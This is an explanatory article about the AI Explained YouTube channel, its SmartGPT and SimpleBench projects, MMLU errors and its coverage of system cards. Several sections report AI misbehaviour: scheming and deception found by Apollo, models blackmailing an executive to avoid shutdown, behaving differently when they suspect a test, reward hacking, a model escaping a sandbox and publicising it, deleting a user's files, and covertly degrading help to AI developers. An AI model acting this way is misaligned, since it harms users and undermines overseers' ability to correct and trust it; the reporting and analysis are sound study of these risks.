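# AI Explained: Philip's YouTube analysis of AI models and safety reports, and his SimpleBench test

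## Who makes AI Explained, and how does he work?

AI Explained is a YouTube channel about artificial intelligence, made by a British creator who goes by Philip. He reads the papers and safety reports that AI companies publish, tries their new models and tells viewers what he finds. He also wrote SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning for AI models. The channel is still running. Summify's *AI Explained*, an aggregator's list of his videos, includes one from 10 November 2026 on Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

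His subject has its own vocabulary. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is not now. A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model on its abilities, safety tests and known faults. The card for Claude 4 in May 2025 ran to 120 pages, and the one for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 ran to 319. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. Data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, which inflates the model's score.

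Philip has also released the videos as a podcast since 2024. It had 61 episodes by late July 2026, and its description calls it "hype-free". His newsletter, Signal to Noise, is free with premium options and comes out irregularly, with no issues between late May and early November 2025. He says its readers include people at OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind. He also runs AI Insiders, a paid community on the membership site Patreon with extra videos and a chat server. *Philip L*, his author page at the online magazine Big Think, says the community has more than 1,000 professionals in 30 industries.

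Philip's newest project is LM Council, an app in which several AI models answer the same question in one group chat. He launched it in November 2025 in Signal to Noise's *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app*, where he said he was its sole developer, assisted by AI. The app includes a page of benchmark scores and revives the project that first got him noticed, with a mode in which one model reflects on the others' answers.

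### SmartGPT

In 2023 Philip set out to show that GPT-4's published scores understated what it could do. He opened *GPT 4 is Smarter than You Think* with a question from a TED talk about the model's failings, which asked how long 30 pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five take five hours. GPT-4 answered 30 hours. His system, SmartGPT, got it right every time he asked.

SmartGPT ran GPT-4 through a sequence of prompts. Philip first asked the model to work through the question step by step, using wording from a recent paper on prompt design. He ran this prompt about three times per question. A language model picks its words partly at random, so some attempts would be right and others wrong. He then asked GPT-4 to act as a "researcher" and find the flaws in each attempt, and finally as a "resolver" to choose the best attempt and improve it. He kept the stages separate because GPT-4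 did worse when one prompt asked for everything at once. Philip guessed that the step-by-step wording steered the model towards the kind of text found in tutorials and expert explanations, but said nobody knew for sure.

He tried the system on parts of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), then the standard test of a model's knowledge:

| MMLU subject | Question alone | "Step by step" added | Full SmartGPT |
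|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic (25 questions) | 68% | 74–75% | 84% |
| College mathematics (15 questions) | 40% | 53.5% | 60% |
| Machine learning | 65% | 71.6% | 80% |

These are small samples. GPT-4 got four more questions right in formal logic and three more in mathematics. Philip had no programming access to GPT-4, so he pasted in every prompt by hand, under a limit of 25 messages every three hours. He also chose subjects he expected to be hard, and stopped testing high school psychology and prehistory because GPT-4 kept getting everything right. He concluded that about half of GPT-4's errors were fixable. That fits the logic result better than the mathematics one, where a third of the errors went away. Applying the same fraction to the whole test, he estimated that GPT-4's official 86.4% could become about 93%, and predicted it would probably pass 95% within the year.

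Josh Stapleton, a machine learning engineer then working on a master's degree at Imperial College London, provided the software for a proper trial. In Philip and Stapleton's *SmartGPT* (2023), a video released that August, Philip explained that running the full system across the test would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so they removed the researcher and the resolver and kept two simpler techniques. For 21 subjects that required step-by-step reasoning, they wrote sample questions with the reasoning spelled out for the model to imitate. They then collected nine answers to each question from the model and used the majority answer.

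On a representative 2,850 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, this version of GPT-4 scored 88.4%, two points above OpenAI's own figure. The older GPT-3.5, which they ran on the entire test, rose from 70% to 73.7%. The best-known SmartGPT result doesn't test whether a model can improve by criticising itself, because the system no longer included self-criticism. Philip was open about that, and also about having used newer versions of the models than OpenAI had, which makes the results a little harder still to compare.

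Later evidence supported his broader point that a score depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions. In December 2023 Google announced 90.0% on MMLU for its Gemini model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from a Stanford research centre that runs its own model tests, traces much of that figure to the prompting. The same model scored 83.7% with the ordinary method and 90.04% with Google's more elaborate one. His own August run and Google's December result both fell well short of the forecast of 95% within the year.

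### The errors in MMLU

The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reports that the heads of Google and Meta both quoted MMLU scores to promote their models. Philip and Stapleton found a problem with the test because they were grading by hand. One business ethics question offered answers such as "134" and "234" but omitted the numbered statements those digits referred to. Philip tracked down the original source and saw that whoever compiled the test had failed to copy the statements. An automatic grader would have marked the model's confused reply wrong without flagging the missing statements.

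He spent weeks checking GPT-4's supposed mistakes against their sources. Philip and Stapleton reported at least 80 faulty questions and "likely hundreds", enough to shift a score by up to two percentage points when only a tenth of a point separated some models on leaderboards. In business ethics, 13 of the 100 questions lacked vital context. The two published their models' answers for anyone to inspect and contacted some of the test's authors.

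Ten months later, in the academic paper *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The experts judged whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one answer was right, and whether the official key agreed. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty, or roughly 900 questions, so Philip's "likely hundreds" was right and, if anything, cautious. In business ethics, where both teams reviewed the same 100 questions, the experts found 14 unclear ones and Philip's team found 13.

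Gema and colleagues also found things that two people checking by hand could not have established. The errors were spread very unevenly, affecting 57% of the virology questions but none in nine other subjects. In the worst subjects, the errors changed which model looked best. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th in virology on all the questions and joint first on the sound ones. In professional law and formal logic, some models agreed with the official key on faulty questions at least as often as on good ones. That may be a sign of data contamination, since a model is unlikely to arrive at a wrong official answer unless it has seen it before.

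Philip called the benchmark "broken" in his video's title, but a commenter in *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, on the forum LessWrong, thought the word too strong. The commenter wrote that nearly every dataset contains some wrong labels, often around 10% in tests of this kind, and that MMLU probably had only 1–2%. The audit puts the rate several times higher than that guess, though still below the commenter's figure for similar tests. MMLU could still distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it was poor at ranking two strong models a point apart, which is what companies were using it for. Philip returned to the subject that December in *Phi-2, Imagen-2, Optimus-Gen-2* (2023).

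On the first "about" page for his benchmark, *Simple Bench*, Philip described himself as the person who "first exposed the numerous errors in the MMLU" and said the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was among those who celebrated the work. The page doesn't quote Karpathy. Gema and colleagues credit Philip's video by name, alongside an essay by Daniel Erenrich from the same year, but they don't say which came first, and they describe their own study as more systematic. This evidence supports only the claim that Philip was among the first to expose the errors.

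### How he makes a video

Philip's method centres on reading everything himself, and he advertises this. For an April 2026 episode of *AI Explained Official Podcast* on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, he promised more than 30 highlights from a 244-page document, based on "reading the paper in full, old-school, no AI summary". Two months later, for Claude Fable 5, he offered over 20 points from a 319-page system card that he said he had spent all day reading. Viewers can't verify how he read these documents, but he links the originals so they can check what he took from them.

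The episode of 6 February 2026 is typical. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had come out within 26 minutes of each other, with about 250 pages of reports between them, including Anthropic's 212-page system card. Philip covered them in a 20-minute video. It has an introduction of under a minute, then six timed chapters on whether the models are speeding up AI development; how well they do office work; "overly agentic behaviour" (a model doing more than its user asked); who should not use Opus; whether the release is a step-change; and last, Claude's "personhood", which gets about five minutes. Below the chapter list, he links to both companies' announcements and system cards, the pages behind four of the benchmarks, and replies posted by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

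Because Philip covers the reports at more than 12 pages a minute, he has to leave out nearly everything in them. He describes what he keeps as the most interesting moments, so the selection depends on his taste and judgement. Viewers who want to know what he left out have to open the links.

He adds his own tests where he can. For Claude 4 these included a coding test, and the notes to several later episodes mention private testing or a new SimpleBench result. He also looks at how a company got its headline score. The Chinese company Moonshot AI claimed that its Kimi K2 Thinking model had scored a record 44.9% on a hard knowledge exam. He pointed out in Signal to Noise that this was a record only in the division that lets models use tools, including web search, and that a search can turn up leaked answers. He wrote that without tools the model was near the top but not first.

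### Money and early access

Some of his income comes directly from his audience. AI Insiders cost $7 a month in November 2025 and $9 in early 2026, according to the episode notes. LM Council also has paid tiers, for which he offers a discount code. He earns money from YouTube advertising too, but in 2023 he said that a month of ad revenue would not have paid for the first hour of the full SmartGPT run.

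The rest comes from sponsors. Their links usually appear near the top of the episode notes and include the channel's name in the address. In May 2025, *AI Improves at Self-improving* carried a link for Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models. That winter, Philip ran links in *AI Explained Official Podcast* for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Other regular sponsors are AssemblyAI, which sells speech recognition, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people towards careers it considers high-impact, including work on AI risk.

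None of these five makes the frontier models he reviews, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but subtler ones remain. MATS and 80,000 Hours both want more people to take AI risk seriously and work on it, so they would have little reason to advertise on a channel that made the risks sound trivial. Epoch AI is a sponsor, and Philip also relies on its scores for the benchmark page in LM Council. He has a stake of his own in the app, which is worth more to customers if no single model is best at everything. On that early SimpleBench page, Philip also invited sponsorship of the benchmark and offered to test companies' private models, which would have meant taking money from the firms he was ranking. None of this is evidence that a sponsor or customer has changed a verdict.

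Companies can also give reviewers early access to models. Philip disclosed in the first line of his notes to *Claude 4* that he had the model before its release, but not what conditions, if any, came with the access. Early access gives a reviewer time to test properly, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which can leave him out next time. He discloses his sponsors less fully in writing. Their links are easy to see, but the notes do not label them as paid.

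Pressure to attract viewers may matter more than any of these. YouTube rewards clicks, and the channel's titles reflect that. Although AI Explained is supposedly free of hype, its videos listed in September 2026 included "GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried" and "AI is getting a little out of control".

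## What do the videos find in model releases and safety reports?

When a company releases a model, Philip checks whether the headline scores support its marketing claims, and he searches the system card for behaviour that the announcement left out. His video of 10 July 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is mostly about scores, while he spends more time on safety in his videos on Anthropic's Claude models.

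### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, in the same week that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released new models. In AI Explained's *This Was Not a Normal Set of Model Release* (2026), Philip compared Sol with Claude Fable 5, Terra with Claude Opus and Luna with Claude Sonnet. His main claim was that OpenAI's model generally cost about a third as much as its Claude counterpart, and he said its results weren't always worse.

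His best evidence came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long work tasks that UC Berkeley helped to lead. About 300 experts worked on it, it covers 55 industries, and every task comes from a project that a human expert had already completed. Philip added that the test is new, so its answers are less likely to have reached Sol's training data. He gave scores and costs for four tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Cost |
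|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (work tasks) | almost 54% | 45% | Sol cheaper |
| Artificial Analysis coding index | 80 | 77 | Sol cheaper |
| Automation Bench (office workflows) | 0.7 points ahead | – | almost equal |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | – | slightly ahead | Fable about triple |

Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* confirms that OpenAI reported Sol ahead of Fable on the first two, though OpenAI chose to advertise these results. A podcast from the software company Mastra also put Sol level with Fable at a third of the price. The one-third figure is a rule of thumb, and Automation Bench is a clear exception.

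Philip then challenged the coding evidence. Sol also did well on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, but the Artificial Analysis index already includes that test, along with DeepSWE, whose reliability people had questioned. Sol's apparent run of wins therefore came down to two measures. Sol had no published results on two harder coding benchmarks, FrontierSWE and SWE Marathon. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 led SWE Marathon, where one attempt can take hours, and Fable trailed.

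Philip thought data from Cursor, an AI coding tool that Musk's company had acquired, had helped Grok. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) confirms the acquisition and reports that the company trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. That makes his explanation plausible but doesn't show how much the data contributed to the score.

Cheaper rivals were a bigger problem for OpenAI's pitch. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 72 on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building software from plain-language requests. Sol scored 81 but cost about 35 times as much. Anyone who would switch from Fable to Sol to save money has the same reason to switch from Sol to Muse Spark, Grok 4.5 or the Chinese model GLM 5.2. This is the most useful argument in the video because buyers can also apply it to the next release.

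Philip was less careful about Muse Spark's high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard knowledge test. He reminded viewers that Scale AI had co-created the exam, said that Scale AI "was bought by Meta", and added, "Data contamination, anyone." Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025 but did not buy the company. A stake that large is still grounds for suspicion, but Philip offered no evidence that the questions had reached Muse Spark's training data.

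Philip's own trials of Sol had mixed results. He gave it the prompt he had used on Fable, for a small game in the style of Pokémon, and Sol produced a result within 20 minutes, while Fable had taken more than an hour. Sol made the better title page but got the sound settings wrong twice, and Philip found Fable's game more visually striking. On SimpleBench, even the Pro version of Sol scored about ten points below Fable. Sol scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract pattern recognition, but Philip considered that a good result because the other models with scores were below 2%. He believed Anthropic hadn't run Fable on it because of the cost.

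Late in the video, Philip turned to safety. He reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found universal jailbreaks for Sol within hours, and more easily than for Fable. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal one works across many kinds of request. OpenAI had dealt with those jailbreaks, but the Institute expected testers to find similar ones.

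He then shared a comment from an Anthropic researcher who was worried about Sol's alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). The researcher pointed to the jailbreaks and to Sol's high rate of reward hacking (cheating to get credit for a task without properly doing it), and hoped that OpenAI had not rushed the release to keep up with Fable. Philip said where the researcher worked but didn't remind viewers that Anthropic had just lost ground to Sol. He also asked whether the US government would block Sol. The question had some basis, since the government took Fable 5 offline that June, according to the notes to Prompting Curiosity's *When the Most Powerful Model Comes With a Bouncer* (2026).

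The video doesn't mention Sol's accidents. Mastra described widely shared posts saying Sol had deleted one user's files and cancelled all of a business's active subscriptions. It also reported that OpenAI's head of safety had quit. Some of this may have come out after Philip finished recording. But the deleted files matter more than nine points on a benchmark to a viewer who is about to give Sol access to a work computer.

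### Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, and Philip published AI Explained's video on them the same day. It covers the system card and a separate 25-page security report, of which he admitted to skimming perhaps ten pages.

Philip began by calming an argument over a post by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher. Bowman had written that Opus 4 might take countermeasures if it judged that a user was doing something seriously wrong, and some people took this to mean that it would report users to the police. Philip said that the behaviour was in the system card, that people could already coax earlier Claude models into it, and that Bowman had since ruled it out in normal use. He also showed the email that Opus 4 had drafted in a test to report falsified clinical trial data, and let viewers decide whether they admired it.

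The finding that surprised Philip most came from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even internally. Anthropic largely blamed a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It then changed the model and released it without having Apollo repeat the tests. Philip called this the funniest part, and summed up Anthropic's position as "hopefully we fix the issue". In fairness to Anthropic, he also pointed out that some of Apollo's prompts had told the model to pursue its goal at any cost.

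Philip also pointed out that an early version of the model had picked up bad behaviour from one of Anthropic's own research papers about misbehaving models, because the paper had ended up in the training data. He wondered whether the first truly dangerous act by an AI might come from a model trained on a warning about that very act.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter level of security and safeguards. Philip was glad that a company was taking the work so seriously, but he told viewers not to read too much into the label, because Anthropic had applied the measures as a precaution and hadn't yet decided whether the model needed them. He didn't play down the risk, citing a trial in which people with access to an unrestricted Opus 4 did far better at planning how to acquire biological weapons than people with only the internet.

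Philip's challenge to Anthropic's figure of 99.8% accuracy on a test of bias was weaker. He wrote a question about a soldier and a librarian, named Emily and Mike, without saying which was which. Opus 4 kept assuming Emily was the librarian, even though one of the answer options allowed for either. That is a failure, but one question can't overturn an average over a large test, and he admitted that a single example was easy to criticize.

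Philip discussed blackmail for a few seconds. He said that Opus 4 would sometimes threaten to reveal an engineer's affair, but only "as an absolute last resort", and he didn't give a rate.

### The blackmail experiments

A month later, Philip devoted a video to the subject, *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* (2025). Anthropic had run a larger study on 16 models from several companies. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the central experiment, in which a model with access to a fictional company's email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m.

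The researchers varied whether the model faced a threat, such as replacement, and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's. They also removed easy alternatives. In one version, the model couldn't appeal to the chief executive or the board because they were out of reach for hours. Philip explained that models usually preferred an ethical route when they had one, and that Anthropic knew of no case of such unethical behavior outside the laboratory.

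Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, covered the study for Fortune and put the highest rate in the headline. Philip spent more time on how the results changed with the set-up:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it had stated that the scenario was real, and 6.5% when it had stated that it was a test.
- Giving a model a name raised the rate from 84% to 96%.
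- Explicit orders not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.
- OpenAI's o3 kept misreading the situation and writing emails as if it were an employee. After the researchers had reworked the scenario to prevent this, it blackmailed 9% of the time.

In another scenario, which the researchers called extremely contrived, most models let the executive die. The researchers excluded six models from that test because those models let him die even when they had nothing to gain. Philip took this as a sign of confusion rather than malice.

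His figures agree with the other accounts, but two of his generalisations go too far. He opened by saying that "every model you have heard of will resort to blackmail", although the rate was 9% for o3 and above 90% for some others. While recording, he also noticed that smarter models seemed to blackmail more often, and compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. That was true of the chart he was looking at, but in the results that the podcast SuperDataScience reported, Pro, Flash and Claude Opus 4 all had rates of 95–96%.

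Philip thought the models almost certainly don't want to blackmail anyone, because the default assumption should be that they want nothing. A language model continues a text in the way its training makes likely. Here the text contained an affair, a deadline and an absent boss, and in most stories such details turn out to matter. He compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun mentioned early in a story should go off later. Anthropic's researchers were less sure. They suspected a mixture of causes, including "an inherent desire for self-preservation", which Philip considered a much bigger claim than the evidence required.

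Philip also argued from the percentages that a model with a secret plan to protect itself should blackmail every time it believes the threat and never when it thinks it is being watched. Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time in the first case and 6.5% in the second. This is evidence against a consistent strategy, but weak evidence about whether the model has desires. People with real motives also act on them only some of the time, and a model that picks its words partly at random would be inconsistent whether or not it had desires. Philip's case that the model was predicting text rather than acting on desire rests more on his starting assumption than on these percentages.

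Philip said that if training leads a model to blackmail, it may not matter whether the model wants to. Either way, he said, a person should approve any irreversible action before an AI takes it. Anthropic made the same recommendation.

CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* reports that two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, don't blackmail in this scenario, but that their written reasoning shows they recognise it as a test. Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it suspected a test, so the later models' results are hard to interpret.

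### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

By April 2026 that difficulty had become one of Philip's main subjects. AI Explained's *Claude Mythos* covers the system card for a model that Anthropic had decided not to sell to the public. The chapter times show that Philip spends about a minute and a half on coding, the usual selling point. He spends nearly five minutes on Mythos's ability to attack computer systems, under the heading "'Terrifying' Landscape", and another five on alignment and the model's awareness of being tested.

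Two automated summaries, Summify's *Claude Mythos* and Video Highlight's *Claude Mythos*, give more detail. Such summaries make mistakes (the one published with the GPT-5.6 transcript gives Philip a false surname), so the points on which both agree are more reliable. According to both, Philip reported that Mythos would lie to achieve a user's goal but showed no sign of hidden goals of its own. In one test, Mythos broke out of a closed environment as instructed, then also publicly posted details of how it had done so.

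They also agree that he was worried about a training error that let the software rewarding the model see its private reasoning part of the time. A model under that pressure might learn to have fewer bad thoughts or to hide them, and someone reading its reasoning could not tell which had happened.

Neither summary mentions the card's most eye-catching item, the 20 hours of psychiatry that Anthropic arranged for the model. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) led with it. Leaving it out would fit Philip's habit of looking past what everyone else is covering. Ars Technica supports his account of the release, reporting that Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies and said it was too good at finding unknown security flaws.

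Fable 5 followed in June, with the same underlying model and extra safeguards for public use. According to Summify's *Claude Fable 5*, Philip's video focused on those safeguards. If Fable classified someone's work as certain kinds of AI development, it could give them worse help without telling them. The summary says Philip saw this as commercial strategy as well as caution. Anthropic had once said it didn't want to speed up AI progress, but now it seemed mainly to want to keep its competitors from doing so.

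Willison (2026), a software developer with a long-running blog, also quoted that passage the same day and credited another blogger, Jonathon Ready, with spotting it. He also quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that a company calling for a slowdown should stop its own staff from using its best model too. Anthropic later apologised and made the interventions visible, according to the podcast *Claude Fable 5 Safety Versus Data Privacy*, so this part of the video quickly went out of date.

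Summify's summary of the video lists other worries. Fable sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation and acted on that. While running a pretend vending business, for example, it skipped refunds because the customers weren't real. Parts of its reasoning had become unreadable. Anthropic had also found it harder than with earlier models to judge whether Fable would seriously help expert teams make chemical or biological weapons. The summary doesn't mention Anthropic's overall finding that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Philip left that finding out of the video too, his viewers heard about specific problems without learning how Fable behaved overall.

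### Model welfare and "personhood"

Anthropic's system cards also discuss whether Claude might have experiences or interests that deserve moral consideration, and Philip nearly always covers this. He presents the topic as worth knowing about regardless of what viewers believe about machine consciousness, and he rarely takes a position himself.

In the Claude 4 video, Philip said that when two copies of Opus 4 talked to each other at length, they tended to drift into what Anthropic named a "spiritual bliss" state, exchanging thanks, emojis and remarks about consciousness and perfect stillness. His description is accurate, and Bowman and Fish discuss the same pattern in *Claude Finds God*, where an interviewer likens it to Eastern mysticism. Philip omitted a more surprising result from the system card, which Alan (2025) quotes in *The Memo*. Even in safety tests that gave the model a specific,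 sometimes harmful, task, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns, so it is harder to attribute the pattern to the models running out of things to say.

Anthropic tried giving Opus 4 the option of ending a conversation, and the model used it when people were abusive or asked for something harmful. Philip predicted that users might no longer be able to abuse later models, because the models would end the conversation.

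AI Explained's February 2026 video on Claude Opus 4.6, *The Two Best AI Models/Enemies Just Got Released Simultaneously*, ends with the question of "personhood", and its notes link to a post that Philip labels "Anthropic Apology". According to Summify's account of that segment, the model asked for memory and continuity and expressed some discomfort at being a product. In the Mythos video, Philip discussed patterns inside the model that loosely match human emotions. One associated with guilt became active when Mythos emptied a file that it couldn't delete. Mythos behaved more destructively when it was made more "relaxed", and less so when it was made more frustrated or paranoid. Philip also noted that Mythos tried to end the conversation when left to talk to itself, whereas earlier models had drifted into bliss.

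Philip doesn't always spend that much time on welfare. His May 2026 video on Opus 4.8, *New Claude*, has one minute on welfare and about three on misalignment. In July, Anthropic published a paper on AI consciousness that Philip called "somewhat disquieting". He mentioned it in the introduction to his GPT-5.6 video and covered it in depth only on Patreon.

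## How does SimpleBench work, and what does it mean that AI now beats the human score?

Philip built SimpleBench because AI models in the early 2020s were passing expert exams but failing questions that a teenager could answer. On his first page about the test, he wrote that it captured "the reasoning deficit found in AI like ChatGPT". For about two years, people outscored every model he tested. In September 2026, two models passed the human score by less than three points, though that score came from only nine people.

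### The questions

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* divides them into questions about space and time, questions about social situations, and trick questions, and they require only high school knowledge. Philip and a co-author, Hemang, described the design in a technical report dated 31 October 2024. They keep nearly all the questions private to prevent data contamination, but anyone can download ten from SimpleBench's *Simple Bench Public*.

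In the first of the ten questions, Beth adds whole ice cubes to a frying pan as each minute begins: four the first time, five the second, an unstated number the third and none the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute over that time, while the pan is frying an egg. How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

The answer is zero, because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg and an ice cube that has spent a minute in it is no longer whole. Beth did add 11 cubes in the third minute, since an average of five per minute over four minutes makes 20 and nine went in during the first two, but that doesn't affect the answer.

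*A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench* (Sane and McLean, 2024), by two engineers at Collins Aerospace, reprinted two more questions. In one, Peter needs CPR and his best friend Paul is the only person around. Their last texts were about a time in childhood when Paul verbally attacked Peter over an expensive Pokémon collection. The question is whether Paul will help. The options include "probably not" and "half-heartedly", and the right answer is "definitely". In the other, Agatha stacks five ham sandwiches in Room A, tapes the top of the uppermost one to the bottom of her walking stick and walks to Room B. The right answer is that four whole sandwiches are in Room A and none are in Room B, presumably because the tape lifts only a slice of bread.

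Philip gives nearly every model the same prompt, telling it that it is an expert at reasoning who always picks the most realistic answer and asking it to think step by step. He leaves out the step-by-step request for OpenAI's o-series, which already reasons that way. Each model answers every question five times, and its score, AVG@5, is the average of the five runs.

### The nine people

The human baseline of 83.7% is the average score of nine volunteers. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from an AI browser company, all nine were native English speakers with at least high school mathematics, and each answered 25 random questions. The team didn't control for IQ or general reasoning ability. Philip and Hemang admitted in their report that, as a "small, self-funded team", they couldn't recruit enough people for a solid average.

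Nine people answering 25 questions each makes 225 answers, or about one per question. When a volunteer got a question wrong, the team couldn't tell from that one answer whether the person had slipped or the question would fool most people. The published average doesn't quite fit a total of 225, since 188 right answers would give 83.6% and 189 would give 84%, so somebody probably answered slightly more or fewer than 25 questions.

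Philip wrote on his first page that English speakers "can score 90%+". He may have been describing an attentive person rather than the average one. If the human score were 90%, no model in Tabbit's September list would have beaten it.

### From 41.7% to 86.6%

The first three scores below come from SimpleBench's leaderboard as of November 2025. The next two come from Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark records, and the last two come from Tabbit's copy of the 8 September 2026 leaderboard.

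| Model | When | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 version | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| *Human baseline* | *2024* | *83.7%* |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 86.6% |

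The standard version of GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%, a tenth of a point below the volunteers. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2. Philip posts new results on his LM Council app before he updates the SimpleBench site.

By 21 November 2026 the SimpleBench team had crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's title and the claim that people outperform every tested model. Plain-text copies of the page don't show the strikethrough, so their readers will believe that people are still ahead and that Fable 5, at 81.9%, is the best model.

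### How much the lead proves

A different nine volunteers would have produced a different average. The standard error measures how far a sample's result typically falls from the result a very large sample would give. For 225 independent answers, 83.7% of them correct, the standard error is √(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 225), or about 2.5 percentage points.

Fable 5.1 leads by 2.9 points, which is little more than one standard error. If people in general were exactly as good as the model, a sample of this size would still score that far below it about one time in eight. Researchers usually want that chance to be closer to one in twenty before they call a difference real.

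And 2.5 points is too low, because the answers aren't independent. They came from nine people, and some people are better at these questions than others. If individual ability varied with a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, which is more than the model's lead.

The model's own score is uncertain too. Running the test five times reduces the effect of luck on any one question, but models tend to get a question right every time or wrong every time. When Sane and McLean ran GPT-4o five times on each of the ten public questions, it was consistently right or consistently wrong on eight of them. The extra runs therefore reduce the uncertainty less than they seem to, and a different set of 213 questions could easily change a model's score by two points.

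Fable 5 trailed the human score by 1.8 points in June, which is also within the noise, so the best models had probably caught up with these volunteers before September. The human lead was clear in 2024, when o1-preview was 42 points behind, or about 17 standard errors. The firmest result on SimpleBench is that the top score more than doubled in two years, because that doesn't depend on how the volunteers did.

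### Why Epoch AI's figures are lower

Epoch AI also publishes SimpleBench results, but it lists lower scores for the models. It has Gemini 3 Pro at 71.7% rather than 76.4%, although it takes the scores from Philip's site and didn't retest the models.

The difference comes from a correction for guessing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists SimpleBench among the 59 tests used in its index of AI capabilities, and explains that Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. With six options, a guesser gets one question in six right, so the corrected score is (score − 1/6) ÷ (5/6), which turns 76.4% into 71.7%.

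The human baseline needs the same correction, which lowers it from 83.7% to 80.4%. Epoch AI's description of the test gives the uncorrected figure, rounded to 84%. Comparing that with Gemini 3 Pro's corrected score of 71.7% suggests a gap of about 12 points, but the gap is 7.3 points on the raw scale and 8.7 on the corrected one. Fable 5.1's corrected score would be 83.9%, which is close to the volunteers' raw score but 3.5 points above their corrected one.

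### Reasoning or suspicion?

On the November 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is worse than guessing. A model can score below chance if it puts its answers in the wrong format, as Epoch AI found with some models on another test, or if the wrong options are designed to tempt it, as many are on SimpleBench.

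The most common complaint about tests like this one is that they reward suspicion. Someone who knows that a question contains a trap will skip the sums and look for the odd detail, such as the egg. Philip already nudges models that way by telling them in the prompt to be realistic. Some of the rise in scores could come from models learning to expect a trick.

Suspicion alone doesn't produce the right answer, though, because a model still has to work out what a hot pan does to ice. The CPR question has no hidden detail, only a childhood quarrel that matters less than a life. *BrainBench* (2026) gives Philip's view some support. Its 100 brainteasers fall into 20 categories, each aimed at one kind of mistake, and the best of eight frontier models scored 80.3%. The researchers concluded that the models had the necessary knowledge but relied on shortcuts that usually work but fail on these questions.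 Since BrainBench also consists of brainteasers, it can't show how often the same shortcuts cause mistakes in ordinary work.

People take those shortcuts too. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* argues that earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models. Both people and the weaker models struggled most with short puzzles where the tempting inference would often have been reasonable.

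A fairer test of whether models merely expect tricks would include similar questions without one, such as a version where Beth drops marbles into a cold pan and the answer is 20. A model that merely expected tricks would get those wrong. SimpleBench's leaderboard gives only one total score per model, so it can't show whether a high score comes from expecting tricks.

Removing the answer options would also help, because a zero among the six answers to the ice-cube question is a hint. The SimpleBench site now has a tab for an open-ended version. The 83.7% human baseline comes from the multiple-choice test, so a fair comparison on the open-ended version would need new human answers.

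### Better prompts

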